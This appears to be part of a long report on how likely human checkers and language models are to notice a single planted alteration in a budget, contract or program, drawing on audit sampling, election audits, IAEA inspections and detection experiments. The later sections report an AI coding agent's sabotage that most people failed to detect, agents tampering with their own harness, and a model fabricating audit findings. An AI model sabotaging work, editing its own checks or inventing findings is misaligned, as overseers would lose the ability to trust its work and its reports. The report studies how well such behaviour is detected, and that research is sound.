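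How carefully to read also depends on how often the checker recognises an alteration when they read it. Suppose a checker has 100 hours to look for a single altered line in a 10,000-line artifact. At five minutes a line, they cover 1,200 lines, and if they recognise 90 per cent of the alterations they read, their chance of finding it is 12 per cent × 0.9, or 10.8 per cent. At one minute a line, they cover 6,000 lines, and even if they recognise only 30 per cent, their chance is 60 per cent × 0.3, or 18 per cent. Quick reading is better here unless the checker recognises fewer than 18 per cent of alterations at that speed. These recognition rates are invented, and choosing between the two speeds in practice requires rates measured for the people or models doing the reading.

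### Risk-limiting election audits

In many American elections, machines count paper ballots, and officials can check the count by drawing ballots at random. One such check is a *risk-limiting audit*. As the statistician Philip Stark (2023) defines it, the audit never changes a correct outcome, and it limits the chance of leaving a wrong outcome uncorrected to a level fixed in advance, such as 5 or 10 per cent. Officials keep drawing ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand.

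The most efficient form of risk-limiting audit is the *ballot-level comparison*. IFES's *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021) describes how people doing one interpret each sampled ballot and compare their reading with the machine's.

Suppose 64,000 people vote and the reported winner leads by 8 per cent, or 5,120 votes. Misreading one ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, by moving a vote from one candidate to the other. The reported winner could therefore have tied or lost only if at least 2,560 ballots, or 4 per cent, were misread. Each ballot drawn would then have at most a 96 per cent chance of matching the machine's record, and the chance that 57 ballots all matched would be at most 0.96 to the power 57, or 9.8 per cent. With a risk limit of 10 per cent, 57 matching ballots are therefore enough to accept the result. Officials usually plan to draw more, so that a few harmless mismatches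 do not force a much larger count.

| Reported lead among 64,000 ballots | Fewest wrong ballots that could erase it | Ballots to draw if all match |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,120 votes | 2,560 | 57 |
| 64 votes | 32 | About 4,440 |
| 2 votes | 1 | 57,600 |

The audit is efficient when the result is clear, because many ballots would have to be wrong to reverse it. Checking a budget for one altered payment is like auditing an election with a two-vote lead, where officials would have to examine 90 per cent of the ballots.

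The size of the units sampled also affects how much must be checked. Stark estimates that auditing a presidential election in California with a 5 per cent risk limit would take about 70 ballots if the reported results were accurate. Comparing whole batches would take about 26,700 ballots. Georgia's 2022 audit counted more than 231,000 ballot cards, while Stark's method would have needed about 1,300.

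Rules that set the sample at a fixed percentage of precincts don't account for the winner's lead. Aslam and colleagues consider a county of 400 equal precincts in which the winner leads by 1 per cent. They assume that nobody would dare to change more than a fifth of the votes in any precinct, so changing the outcome would require altering at least ten precincts. Officials would need to check 103 precincts to have 95 per cent confidence of including an altered one. A rule of checking 1 per cent, which they cite from California, would cover four precincts and have less than a 10 per cent chance of including one.

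The guarantee also depends on the ballots being the ones the voters marked. The requirements in Verified Voting's *RLA Methods* (2020) include paper ballots marked by the voters, a list of every container and the number of ballots in it, and a proper chain of custody. Without these, officials could be comparing the machine's count with ballots that someone had replaced. A council that checks its budget against the departments' requests needs to protect those requests in the same way.

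### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries have not secretly removed nuclear material from the stocks they declare. Its inspectors measure a random sample of the containers in each group, and the agency sets the number with this formula:

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), rounded up

Here *N* is the number of containers, *β* is the acceptable chance of missing a removal, and *D* is the smallest number of containers that could supply the amount of material the agency worries about. To find *D*, inspectors divide that amount by the average content of a container and round up.

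*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) uses an invented plant with 500 cylinders, each containing 60 kilograms of uranium-235. If the amount of concern is 75 kilograms, *D* is 2. Inspectors would need to check 53, 147 or 342 cylinders to reach the IAEA's usual low, medium and high detection levels of 20, 50 and 90 per cent. The formula is approximate, but Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that its answer exceeds the exact one by at most three items in all relevant cases.

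Its assumptions matter more than the approximation. One is that every container in a group holds the same amount. Real contents vary, so the number of containers needed to reach the amount of concern varies too (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017, *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*).

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every affected container they measure. This is reasonable for an empty container, but a small shortage may be within the instrument's margin of error. The IAEA therefore divides the sample among methods of different precision. Bevill and colleagues calculate the detection rate for different numbers of affected containers and report the lowest. In their hypothetical plant, 137 measurements spread over 1,800 containers gave a lowest detection rate of 11.2 per cent. Even a rate this low may have some value, since the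 IAEA also aims to deter countries through the risk of early detection.

The council can use the idea behind *D* by asking how many lines someone would have to alter to gain an amount it worries about. Suppose other checks would catch any line overstated by more than $50,000. Someone would then have to alter at least 20 lines to gain $1 million, and a sample of 1,390 lines would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. To gain only $50,000, they would need to alter just one line, and the council would again need to sample 9,500 lines for the same chance of including it.

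### Choosing the lines

These calculations assume that the checker chooses lines at random and that nobody preparing the artifact knows which ones. A person who picks lines that feel random may avoid long or tedious ones without realising it. Taking every 20th line is easier but can miss a whole type of entry if the document has a repeating pattern. If each department has 200 lines and lists repairs on its seventh line, a checker who starts at line 1 and takes every 20th line will never see a repair payment. The IPPC recommends choosing the starting point at random, but that only partly solves the problem.

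The sample should be drawn after the artifact is final, as with the coin tosses in Freivalds' check, so that nobody can take extra care with the chosen lines and neglect the rest. The council can first store a hash of the budget and of the documents it will be checked against, then draw line numbers with dice or a random-number generator, and check those lines in the hashed version. Similarly, operators of some nuclear plants submit their operating data to an electronic mailbox in near real time, and IAEA inspectors then arrive at random and at short notice. The operators have to commit to their figures before they know whether anyone will check them.

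The IPPC rules out repeating a correctly drawn sample in the hope of a different result, because anyone who draws enough samples will eventually get a clean one.

Checkers can instead sample from the lines that look most suspicious. If a checker spends all 300 checks on the 500 contractor payments, and one of those payments has been altered, the chance of finding it is 60 per cent. Those payments make up 5 per cent of the lines, so this beats an ordinary random sample whenever the chance that the alteration is among them is more than 5 per cent. A checker with even a rough idea of who might benefit from an alteration should usually use that idea to choose which lines to check.

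The result of a targeted check applies only to the lines the checker looked at. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001) forbids auditors to project results from such a selection to the items they did not test. Targeted checks also give no protection against risks nobody thought of. Drawing at random within strata avoids both problems because every line has some chance of selection, and the checker can still concentrate on the riskier group.

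### What counts as one item

A budget divides into lines, but the obvious unit in a contract or program may be too small to judge alone. Suppose one clause defines "Affiliate" to include a particular contractor, and another, 40 pages later, exempts affiliates from penalties for late work. Each clause looks ordinary by itself. A checker who draws a tenth of the clauses at random has a 10 per cent chance of seeing any given one, but only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing both of these.

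When two or more controls reduce a risk only in combination, the PCAOB tells auditors to treat them as a single procedure. A contract checker can likewise treat each obligation as one unit, along with every definition and exception that affects it. Drawing a random tenth of the obligations then gives a 10 per cent chance of seeing the penalty for late work with both clauses attached. In code, the unit could be one thing the program does, such as approving a refund, along with all the functions and settings involved.

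These larger units take longer to read, and they overlap. The overlap is partly useful, because the parts that the artifact relies on most are more likely to be selected. If 30 of a contract's 200 obligations use the same definition, a sample of 20 obligations has about a 97 per cent chance of including that definition. But overlap makes altered items harder to count. If a single edit to that definition affects all 30 obligations, the checker should calculate the sample size with *d* = 30. If the edit matters only for the one obligation about late work, *d* is still 1.

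## How often people notice a planted change

The recognition factor has to come from experiments with planted changes, in which researchers have measured recognition rates from 3 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Much of the variation depends on whether readers knew there was something to find and whether they had a correct version for comparison.

### Spreadsheets

Spreadsheets are closer to the council's budget than any other material researchers have used. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii had 60 undergraduates work alone for 45 minutes on a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) reports that they found 63 per cent of the errors on average and overestimated how well they had done.

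The 45 minutes made a difference. *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) reports a result that Panko had left out of the original paper. People in another group could stop when they felt they had done all they could. They took 32 minutes on average and found 52 per cent of the errors.

Other experiments gave similar results. Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, had 113 MBA students search for eight errors, and by Panko's account they found about half. In an earlier experiment by Galletta's group, qualified accountants did slightly better than other people. Experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than beginners but found almost exactly the same share of the errors. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports an average detection rate of 60 per cent over nine experiments with more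 than 1,000 participants.

That average includes some errors that are much harder to find than others. In one of the studies Panko reviews, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60 per cent of the developers caught even the simplest ones. Half the errors had detection rates below 40 per cent, and three had rates below 10 per cent. Omissions are especially hard to notice, because the reader has to think of something that isn't there. A deliberate alteration is more likely than an accidental error to be at the difficult end of this range.

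The altered line in the council's budget could well be among the harder changes to notice. A careful reader can work out that a formula is wrong because it conflicts with what the spreadsheet is supposed to calculate. But nothing else in the budget conflicts with a $90,000 repair, so a reader who doesn't know what the repair should cost has little reason to question it.

### Program code

People do worse when they inspect code alone. Panko cites experiments in which they found 20 to 40 per cent of the errors in a program.

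How often reviewers notice a fault depends a great deal on what kind of fault it is. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of new code for managing employees' holidays. Each person received one of two versions at random. One was open to SQL injection, a textbook attack in which a program runs text typed by a user as a database command, and 65 per cent of its reviewers found the flaw. The other let an employee buy a negative number of holidays, so that the company would pay the employee instead of charging them, and 14 of its 66 reviewers, or 21 per cent, noticed.

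Both flaws exist because the program did not check what the user had entered. But the holiday flaw is much more like a targeted alteration. It benefits particular people, the rest of the program works, and the code doesn't match any well-known pattern of attack.

Graduate students in a computer security course at Rice University did considerably better in an exercise called Hack-a-Vote. Working in pairs, they altered a voting program of about 2,000 lines so that it could spoil an election. Each pair then had a week, alongside their other work, to examine two programs that other pairs had altered. They were not allowed to compare the code with the original, but they remembered the original from working on it.

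Two pairs of students examined each program. About two-thirds of the changes were found by both pairs, and all but one were found by at least one pair, so a single pair must have found roughly four in five on average. Some students identified the altered code but misjudged what it did, which in real work would still give someone a reason to investigate.

These figures do not measure false alarms. In an experiment published in 2013, security researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use). Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of them may have been more willing to report a possible flaw, so a requester who picks the reviewer with the highest detection rate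 may also get the most false alarms.

### Proofreading and ballots

Proofreaders catch about 81 per cent of simple spelling errors and 66 per cent of more complex ones, according to data that Panko collected. They catch even fewer when the words are longer or the text is more difficult.

These rates probably overstate how often people would notice a planted change in a contract. A reader can spot a spelling error without knowing what the writer meant. But when the dismissed Chanel employee changed "including" to "excluding", the sentence still made sense, so a reader had to know what the release was meant to cover to notice the change. Similarly, a reader would have to know the agreed payment period to notice that it had changed from 30 days to 60.

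Research on voting machines offers a better comparison, because the altered text looks normal. Some American polling places use machines that print a ballot from the choices a voter makes on a screen. The voter is supposed to check the printout before handing it in. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, by Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, tested whether voters would notice errors in a mock election with machines set to print wrong choices. The study had 241 participants, according to MIT Technology Review's *New secure voting machines are still vulnerable*.

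*Voters fail mock election, exposing voting machine flaws* (University of Michigan, 2020) reports that only 6.6 per cent of voters in a mock election noticed a change to their ballots, and only 40 per cent checked their ballots without prompting. Even if everyone who noticed the change was among those who checked, about five in six of those who checked missed it. A sign above the scanner telling voters to verify their ballots did not help.

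Two years later, *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) reported nearly the opposite result. Participants had to compare an altered ballot with the list of candidates they had used to vote, and they made four mistakes over 1,440 contests. Ballot length, the number of altered contests and their position made no difference. Some of the 1,440 contests were unaltered, so these figures don't give an exact detection rate, but participants missed at most four alterations.

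The two results are compatible. Kortum's participants had a trusted original and instructions to use it, so they were doing by eye what a diff program does, while most people in the mock election never checked. Anyone who has a correct version should therefore not leave readers to decide whether to compare, and should use software to compare all but short documents.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

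When there is no correct version, the cheapest measure with good evidence behind it is an instruction. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, had 150 people review 160 lines of code with two planted security flaws. One flaw wrote users' private details to an error log, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups:

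| Instructions to the reviewer | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---:|---:|
| Review the code | 3% | 21% |
| Review it for security problems | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this code | 46% | 68% |

A one-sentence instruction about security raised detection from 3 to 46 per cent for one flaw and from 21 to 61 per cent for the other. People were assigned to groups at random, so the instruction very likely caused the increase. Several people who did not receive it said afterwards that they had been thinking about other things, such as the structure and readability of the code.

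The checklists made no measurable difference, even though both had items that pointed to the two flaws. With about 40 people in each group, the difference between 61 and 68 per cent could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have missed a real gain of ten percentage points, but it rules out another gain as large as the first. Earlier research on checklists is mixed. In one study, students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, but several other studies found no significant difference. Checklists may still help reviewers cover everything, but the claim that they help people notice a planted change is based more on custom than on measured evidence.

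Telling reviewers that a flaw exists, without saying what kind, helps less. After the first review in the holiday experiment, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. On the second look, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the holiday flaw did. In all, 60 of the 146 participants never found the flaw in their version.

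No group reread the code without the warning, so some of this gain could have come from reading it twice. But the code also contained an ordinary programming bug, which 70 people had missed the first time, and nobody reported it on the second reading. That suggests rereading alone helps little, and that people searching for one kind of problem can overlook another.

So the council would probably find more errors by asking a reader to look for overpayments to contractors than by saying that something in the budget may be wrong. If it doesn't know who might benefit, it could ask several people to read the same lines, each with a different question in mind. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which tested it.

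### More readers, slower reading and shorter portions

Software companies have inspected code in teams since the 1970s, and it is well established that more people find more errors. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, cites an experiment in which individuals found 23 per cent of the planted errors in a program, while teams of three found 44 per cent on average and the best team found 63 per cent. In Panko's own experiment, students worked alone and then met in groups of three, which raised the detection rate from 63 to 83 per cent. The rise was largest for the errors that were hardest for individuals to find.

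Surprisingly, the groups found no new errors by meeting, and one group lost an error that a member had already found. All of the gain came from combining three people's lists, which a checker can do without a meeting. If each student had independently had a 63 per cent chance of finding each error, three students together would have found 95 per cent of them. They found only 83 per cent because some errors are hard for everyone to find.

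Inspection manuals also recommend reading slowly. Two sets of records from real software projects, one from Basili and Perricone and one from Russell, seem at first to support this advice. Panko quotes the first two columns below, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Records | Lines per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
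| | 150 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| | 200 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| | 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| | 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Slower readers found far more errors per line, but the slowest never found the most per hour. Reading slowly therefore works better when a team will read the whole artifact, and a moderate speed finds more when most of it will go unread anyway. Panko's students show the same pattern. Those who stopped after 32 minutes found about 1.6 per cent of the errors per minute, compared with 1.4 per cent for those who had to continue for 45.

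These records are imperfect evidence because nobody planted the errors, so the true number is unknown, and because teams may have read quickly through code that looked simple and did contain fewer mistakes. Reading fast also probably reduces detection most for changes that are difficult to see, which are the ones that matter here. The records do show that careful reading is slow. At 150 lines an hour, reading Bun's Rust code once would take more than 800 working days.

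The usual advice is to inspect 200 to 400 lines at a time and stop after two hours. Panko notes that no experiment had systematically varied the size of the portion inspected. The main support comes from Barnard and Price, who reported that inspectors found 72 per cent more errors when the portions were smaller, but that figure comes from inspections they knew about, not from a controlled comparison. Limits like these are sensible because people get tired, but the 72 per cent figure is not reliable enough to use in calculations.

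The limited research available suggests that people are poor at recognising even large errors in spreadsheets. Panko finds no evidence for the common belief that a quick look will at least catch the most serious ones.

### From the laboratory to ordinary work

People probably notice errors more often in experiments than in everyday work. Participants usually know they are looking for errors, and most of these studies always included at least one. Someone who reviews budgets for a living may read hundreds of sound lines for every bad one and stop expecting errors. Participants are also fresh and have little to read. The holiday code was shorter than this section, so a reviewer could finish it before getting bored.

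Reviewers in some experiments get even more help. Ka-Ping Yee inserted bugs into Pvote, a 460-line voting program, and had experts review it. David Wagner, who worked with him, describes the conditions in a message in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013). The two told reviewers that at least one bug was in a particular stretch of 100 lines and warned them to treat the researchers as adversaries. They supplied papers on the program's design and a detailed argument for why the original version was secure, and promised truthful answers to any factual question that the reviewers could have checked for themselves. Such a review measures how well experts find bugs when they know almost exactly where to look, and hardly anyone checking a contract or a budget knows that much.

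Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a real polling place where half of the voters did not look at their printed ballots. The other half looked at theirs for an average of 3.9 seconds, although the ballot had 18 contests. The mock election is therefore a much better guide to what people will do when nobody makes them check than Kortum's near-perfect result, which shows what they are capable of.

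Real reviewers may notice more than the participants in these experiments did. They often know their system well, whereas the participants in most of these experiments were seeing the material for the first time. Reviewers can also ask colleagues what a line is for, come back to it the next day, and run the program. The people in the *Less is More* experiment only read code and had to assume that it passed its tests. A reviewer whose job depends on the result may also try harder than an online volunteer whose reward was a $5 donation to charity.

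Some of the evidence suggests that people notice a planted change more often when they already know what to expect. The Rice students knew the original program, and they did much better than the developers who had not seen the holiday code before. The one person who found the log flaw without any mention of security worked at a bank that warns its staff about exactly that mistake. Andres Freund discovered the XZ backdoor because he was running the software and knew roughly how long a login should take.

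Running a program exposes only the changes that affect the runs someone tries. Wagner and Yee deliberately chose a bug that would survive the test election officials usually run before a vote. People are also likely to be less familiar with work that an AI system produced. A programmer who has maintained a system for ten years knows why most of its lines are there, but nobody knows that about a million lines written in 11 days. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), more than 100 people each worked with an AI coding agent for about five hours, and 94 per cent of them failed to detect its sabotage.

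The council can still improve its chances of catching the change by sending each department its own 200 lines and asking it to compare every amount with its request. A finance officer reading all 10,000 lines would see nothing odd about $90,000 for repairs, but whoever wrote the parks department's request may well remember asking for $40,000.

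## How often language models notice a planted change

If the council doesn't want to ask 50 departments to read their own lines, it can give the whole budget to a language model. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this. GPT-5 took about a minute and a half per document, whereas financial experts said that checking the tables alone in similar documents took four hours on average. At that speed, a model can miss some changes and still be worth using, but the council needs to know how many it misses.

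### Inconsistencies in professional documents

The researchers' benchmark, FIND, has 500 documents, 375 of them for testing. They include labour-market reports, companies' quarterly accounts, and disclosures by local governments that issue bonds. The median length is 35,000 tokens, or about 60 pages. A financial expert inserted one inconsistency into each document. In one, the text gives a town's free cash as $32,813,163 but the table below gives $38,813,163, a one-digit change similar to the council's.

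The models had to list any conflicting passages in a document and explain the conflict, with no hint about where to look. A model scored a hit if anything on its list matched the inserted inconsistency. GPT-4.1 judged the matches, and its judgments agreed almost perfectly with people's on a sample of 200 answers.

*Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), by researchers at the company Kensho, reports that GPT-5, from August 2025, found 64 per cent of the inserted inconsistencies and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61 per cent. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, later found 76 per cent.

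| Type of document | Average length in tokens | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labour-market reports | 10,000 | 87% | 92% |
| Credit analyses of bond deals | 12,000 | 67% | 83% |
| Companies' quarterly reports | 63,000 | 73% | 84% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 63% |
| Local governments' bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% | 60% |

The council's budget is roughly 125,000 tokens long, so the bond disclosures are the best guide to how often a model would notice a change in it. Even a 60 per cent detection rate is probably optimistic for the altered repair payment, because every inconsistency in FIND conflicts with something else in the same document and the repair payment does not.

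GPT-5 also listed an average of 2.6 problems per document that nobody had inserted. Experts examined a sample from each type of document and judged about half of these to be real inconsistencies that the original authors had missed. On 50 research papers, 136 of 196 such findings were real. In financial documents and books, a checker would face a little over one false alarm per document. Some findings were hard to classify, since the financial experts at first agreed on only 59 per cent of the items and settled the others by discussion.

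Lovering and colleagues also tested the models on a draft of their own paper in which they had planted one mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro found it and GPT-5 did not, but between them the models found five real mistakes that the researchers had overlooked.

The models did much worse on errors that had occurred naturally. Analysts had found inconsistencies in 45 published financial reports, and no model found more than 11 per cent of them. Most were totals that did not match long columns of figures. Finding an inconsistency required 19 separate pieces of evidence on average, compared with about five in the main test. Ordinary software is better for checking such totals, as it is for the invoices in FinBalance.

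The accuracy of these detection rates also depends on the answer key. The FIND team spent about two hours creating, labelling and reviewing each inconsistency. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in research papers. When they checked 40 of the errors by hand, they judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. A model that correctly left either of those two unflagged would be marked as missing an error.

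### Contracts and a model that flagged nearly everything

For *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues made more than 7,500 altered contracts from two collections of real American ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the changes, which included vague wording, missing terms, misused definitions and broken cross-references. About half of the changes conflicted with another part of the contract and the rest with the law. Each contract had about three changes on average, so a model had several chances to notice that something was wrong.

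In the simplest test, a model read both original and altered contracts and answered yes or no to whether each contained any discrepancy. On one of the two collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall above 90 per cent for every type of change, but its accuracy, the share of all its answers that were right, was only 47 to 50 per cent.

The two figures are consistent if the model flagged almost every contract. A model that flags 92 of 100 altered contracts and 95 of 100 originals catches 92 per cent of the altered ones, but only 97 of its 200 answers, or 48.5 per cent, are right. The published figures imply flagging rates very close to these.

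Some of the originals may well have contained real flaws, as FIND's documents did, so some of the flags on them may have been correct. But a lawyer who gets a warning about nearly every contract learns little from the warnings. The other three models flagged fewer contracts but were no more useful, since none of the four exceeded 56 per cent accuracy on any type of change.

In a harder test, the models had to point to each discrepancy and explain it. Giving them one worked example reduced the number of discrepancies they missed but increased false alarms. This trade-off is common, so a higher detection rate after a change of prompt may show only that the model flags more things overall.

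The four models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. They date from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and most were small, cheap models even then. CLAUSE is therefore better evidence about how to interpret a detection rate than about what a current model can find in a contract. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It reports that models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B struggled to find errors in more than 900 financial documents, especially when this took complex reasoning.

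### Invented findings

A model that has failed to read a document may still produce a list of errors in it. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted a spelling mistake, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase in each of 150 academic papers. For example, they reversed a claim by changing "improvements" to "deteriorations", and made a phrase absurd by changing "supply chain" to "dolphin choir". They asked the free version of Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model from late 2025, to find the changes in 60 of the papers.

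| How the model received the papers | Changes planted | Changes found |
|---|---:|---:|
| One at a time | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Small batches | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Large batches | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

Given the large batches, the model returned complete tables of findings, with page numbers and explanations, and did not report any difficulty. Nearly all of the findings were invented. They included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", phrases that appear in none of the papers. These resemble the absurdities the researchers had planted, so the model had apparently inferred what kind of answer they wanted.

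The collapse on large batches may have happened because the model failed to open many of the papers, which the researchers supplied as links for it to fetch. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate this explanation from an effect of batch size. The batch sizes make failed fetching more likely. Each large batch had eight papers, and the model found 15 of the 21 changes in a small batch of seven. One extra paper seems unlikely to have caused the collapse by itself.

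Either way, the council should put the text directly into the prompt instead of sending a link, and require the model to quote the passage behind each finding. A program can then reject any finding whose quotation isn't in the document. This removes findings based on invented passages, but it doesn't catch changes the model missed.

### Code and technical files

Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) created BinaryAudit to test whether AI agents can find backdoors in software without its source code. They put backdoors into real network programs, compiled the programs into binaries of about 40 megabytes, and gave the agents the tools that specialists use to analyse such files. To pass, an agent had to identify the backdoor and point to its location.

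The leaderboard at Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* covers models up to early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest detection rate, 49 per cent, but Gemini also raised false alarms on 17 per cent of its attempts at clean programs. GPT-5.2 Codex detected 46 per cent of backdoors with no false alarms, which makes it the more useful checker for most purposes. The benchmark has only 33 tasks in total, so small differences between models mean little.

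How long a model could reason made a large difference. GPT-5.2 Codex reached 46 per cent at its highest reasoning setting but only 9 per cent in its ordinary version. A checker who tries a model once on its default setting could badly underestimate it.

A model can also raise few false alarms because it hardly flags anything. Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2* gives results for a clean copy of Sozu, a program that distributes web traffic between servers. Eleven of 14 models reported no backdoor in any run, including GPT-5, which found only 2 per cent of the backdoors in the other programs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2.5 reported a backdoor in the clean copy every time.

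Models do much better when they have the source code and a record of what changed. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) added pairs of edits to real records of AI agents revising their own software. The two edits in a pair were in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. A model received all the changes, most of them harmless, along with the earlier versions of the files, and had to identify the lines that broke a rule.

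| Model | Harmful edits found | Harmless edits flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.7% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for this task | 83.4% | 81.2% |

Qwen, in the last row, found nearly as many harmful edits as the best models, but it also flagged four-fifths of the harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same problem in the contract test.

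When Wang and colleagues showed models the exact lines to judge, Claude Opus 5 answered correctly 90.4 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 56 per cent. Gemini's low score in the table was therefore not due only to failing to find the right lines. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to write the edits. They paired each harmful edit with a harmless one from the same source, which should have reduced that advantage, since the model's style could not reveal which edit was harmful.

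These rates apply when someone already has a trusted original and needs help judging a long list of differences, not when a program is new and has no earlier version.

The newest of these tests used Claude models from the autumn of 2026. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) studied a private collection of notes, instructions and small programs that AI tools edited every day. Its documentation already contained 47 outdated statements, and the author planted 20 more errors. Three models then checked the documentation against the files, three times each.

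| Model | Planted errors found | Real out-of-date statements found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% | 41% |

The nine runs produced eight false alarms in total, far fewer than in most of the other tests. Opus may have done worse than Sonnet on the real statements because it passed the reading to copies of Haiku, but the study did not test that explanation.

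All three models found a much larger share of the planted errors than of the real ones. The gap might have been wider if an earlier check by a language model had not supplied 22 of the 47 real errors, since those were presumably easier for a model to find. Twelve of the 47 were missed in all nine runs. The test used one person's collection and only 20 planted errors, but its result, like the results on FIND's natural errors, suggests that planted changes make models look better than they are.

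### Length and position

Many of the misses in FIND were on long documents. After adjusting for document type and inconsistency type, Lovering and colleagues found that detection rates fell by 2.6 percentage points for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 4.0 for Claude Sonnet 4, for every additional 10,000 tokens. On this estimate, GPT-5's rate would fall by about 13 points with an extra 50,000 tokens.

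This is a correlation, and longer documents may contain harder inconsistencies. The models did not reach the limit on answer length, so that limit did not cause the misses. The researchers cut off documents at 105,000 tokens, so the estimate does not extend to much longer artifacts. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 92 per cent on the short labour reports to 60 per cent on the bond disclosures, which suggests that newer models still have the problem in a milder form.

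Dividing a document into parts should help, but it can separate two passages that contradict each other. If one part of a contract sets a payment period of 30 days and another sets 60, a model that sees only one of them cannot detect the contradiction. The council's budget is easier to divide because the model needs only a department's request to check that department's 200 lines, which come to about 2,500 tokens.

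There is less evidence about how a change's position affects detection. Kensho lists evidence that appears late among the remaining causes of failure, but FIND does not vary position systematically, and most of its conflicting passages are in the first half of the document. Parekh and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models used information less accurately when it was in the middle of a long text than when it was at either end. A checker could run the model twice, with the sections in a different order each time, but none of these studies measured how much that would help.

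### Deletions

Models are much worse at noticing missing text than added text, even when given the original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and records of code changes. It then gave models both versions and asked which lines were missing, a task a text diff would have done perfectly.

The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its reported lines that really were missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71 per cent. On code changes, no model exceeded 40 per cent. When the researchers added lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested scored at least 86 per cent on code changes and nearly 100 per cent on poems.

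Fu and colleagues suggest that language models miss deletions because of how attention works. Attention is the process that relates each piece of a text to other pieces, and a gap is not a piece of text that it can pick out. This fits their finding that scores rose by 36 per cent on average when they put a marker wherever they had removed something. A checker could not use such markers to find deletions, because placing them requires knowing where the deletions are.

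Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, at least for poems and lists of numbers, which suggests that a single missing clause would be hard for them to notice. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, but later work has found the same weakness in newer ones.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, from November 2025, on sets of acceptable answers. Some sets contained a wrong answer and others lacked a right one. In the part of the test with complete answer keys, the model detected 94 per cent of the wrong answers and 64 per cent of the missing ones. However, it also reported something missing from 54 per cent of the complete sets, and the difference between 64 and 54 per cent was small enough to be due to chance.

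*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can notice errors in AI-written notes of medical consultations. The researchers made 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound version and a version with one error, and a model scored each version after reading the consultation transcript. Across eight task setups, the faulty version got the lower score at a rate of 0.79 to 0.94 when a fact was added or altered, and 0.50 to 0.63 when one was missing. Guessing would give 0.5. Rewording the prompt, repeated votes and automatic prompt improvement did not make detection of missing facts usable, except when the improved prompt changed the task itself.

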